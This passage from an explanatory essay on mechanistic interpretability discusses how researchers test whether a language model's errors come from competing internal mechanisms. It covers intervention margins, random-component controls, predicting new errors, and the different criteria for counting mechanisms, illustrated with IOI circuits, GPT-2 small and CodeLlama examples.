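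A component may also have contributed to an error even if intervening on it doesn't repair the error. If two competing components each lower the margin by 1.5 more than usual and the margin is −2, restoring either one raises it only to −0.5, so the answer is still wrong. Backup components can also take over from one that has been altered. In the audit of prompts with "the keys", deleting the suspicious feature did not help, but several features together could have caused the harm. A successful repair is unconvincing if the intervention simply pushes the model towards one answer, as a steering vector did for contradictions.

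### Predicting new errors and using random controls

If the earlier tests suggest a rule, such as "animal-related objects favour the giver's name", the researcher should write it down before testing it on new names, places and sentence templates. If the rule works only for the names that suggested it, it may describe a coincidence. Successful predictions are evidence for a describable mechanism rather than noise. They do not show that the mechanism is outside the main circuit, because a flaw inside that circuit can be just as predictable. Carry errors, for instance, occur mostly where the carry potential is close to a whole number.

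uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give an example of a predictable failure, although it concerns a circuit's departure from its model rather than a wrong answer. The task is to complete sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The circuit departed most from the model when the prompt had a late year and the replacement prompt an early one, such as 1601. Only a few endings are possible after 1694 but almost all are after 1601, so someone could have predicted the pattern in advance. The circuit's top answer still matched the model's in the ten worst cases.

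Margins are a more sensitive test of a rule than error counts. Suppose an object lowers the margin by 1 logit on every IOI prompt. With the average and spread used above, the error rate would rise from 0.7% to about 4%. Because the model would still be right about 96% of the time, counting errors might suggest that the rule usually fails, but measuring the margins would show that it holds on every prompt.

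Experiments that restore or remove suspected components also need a comparison with random components. If restoring ten suspected heads repairs 70% of the errors and restoring ten random heads repairs 60%, most of the effect doesn't depend on which heads are restored. Random extensions of the IOI circuit likewise reproduced some of the model's errors. A fair comparison uses many random sets, matched to the suspected components in number, layer and typical strength.

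It is especially important to compare circuits of the same size. When Mahale pooled circuits of all sizes, conclusions about where in the network the task takes place differed more often between real searches than between random circuits. When he compared only circuits of the same size, the conclusions from real searches differed less often than those from random circuits. The pooled result was misleading because very large random circuits include almost every component and so all lead to the same conclusion.

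Outperforming random components is also not enough, because it shows that the selected components matter but not that they carry information specific to the error or that no other set would work as well. The 12 neurons in the capital-city experiment passed this test, and every circuit in the study of rare and common words outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size.

### What counts as a separate mechanism

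Researchers can agree on all these results and still disagree about how many mechanisms a network has. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) divides a mechanistic explanation into the algorithm a network follows and where in the network that algorithm is located. Two mechanisms could therefore count as separate because they use different components or follow different rules. Another criterion could be whether they developed separately during training.

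Counting mechanisms by their components makes competition easy to test, because one can alter the rival without touching the main circuit. But it can overcount. By this standard, Makou and colleagues found up to 15 ways of copying a word in each model, although the transfer tests suggest only one. It can also undercount. Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues, who found that the same head in an IOI circuit can carry different signals for different sentence templates while keeping its general role.

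Counting mechanisms by the rules they implement avoids treating every redundant route as a new mechanism, but more than one rule may fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studied small networks for which researchers could list every possible explanation, and found that several algorithms fitted the same internal values perfectly. Unless the rules make different predictions on new inputs, the count depends on how someone chooses to describe them.

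Training history is harder to use. It can't show on its own whether a model has one mechanism or two, because one algorithm can develop in stages and two unrelated rules can develop together. Still, if copying appeared early in training and a preference for certain phrases appeared later, one could call them separate even if they now share attention heads. Saved snapshots of the model could show the order, and retraining without some of the data could show what produced each part.

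These standards give different answers for cases discussed earlier:

| Case | Counted by components | Counted by rules | Counted by training history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rare and common words | Up to 15 in each model | One | More than one only if separate routes developed separately |
| Copying or recalling a word, depending on a cue | Two | Two | Two if the abilities developed separately |
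| "Bone" making GPT-2 small choose "Courtney" | One or two, depending on whether the added heads belong to the circuit | One, until someone can state a rule for the object's influence | Two if that influence developed separately |
| A CodeLlama head that always supports "))" alongside one that tracks open parentheses | Two | Two | Two if the preference and the tracking developed separately |

The choice also changes the explanation of an error. If 50 heads outside the main circuit together outweigh it but follow no common pattern, they are a competing mechanism under a definition that requires only separate components, but their effect is noise under one that also requires a separate rule.
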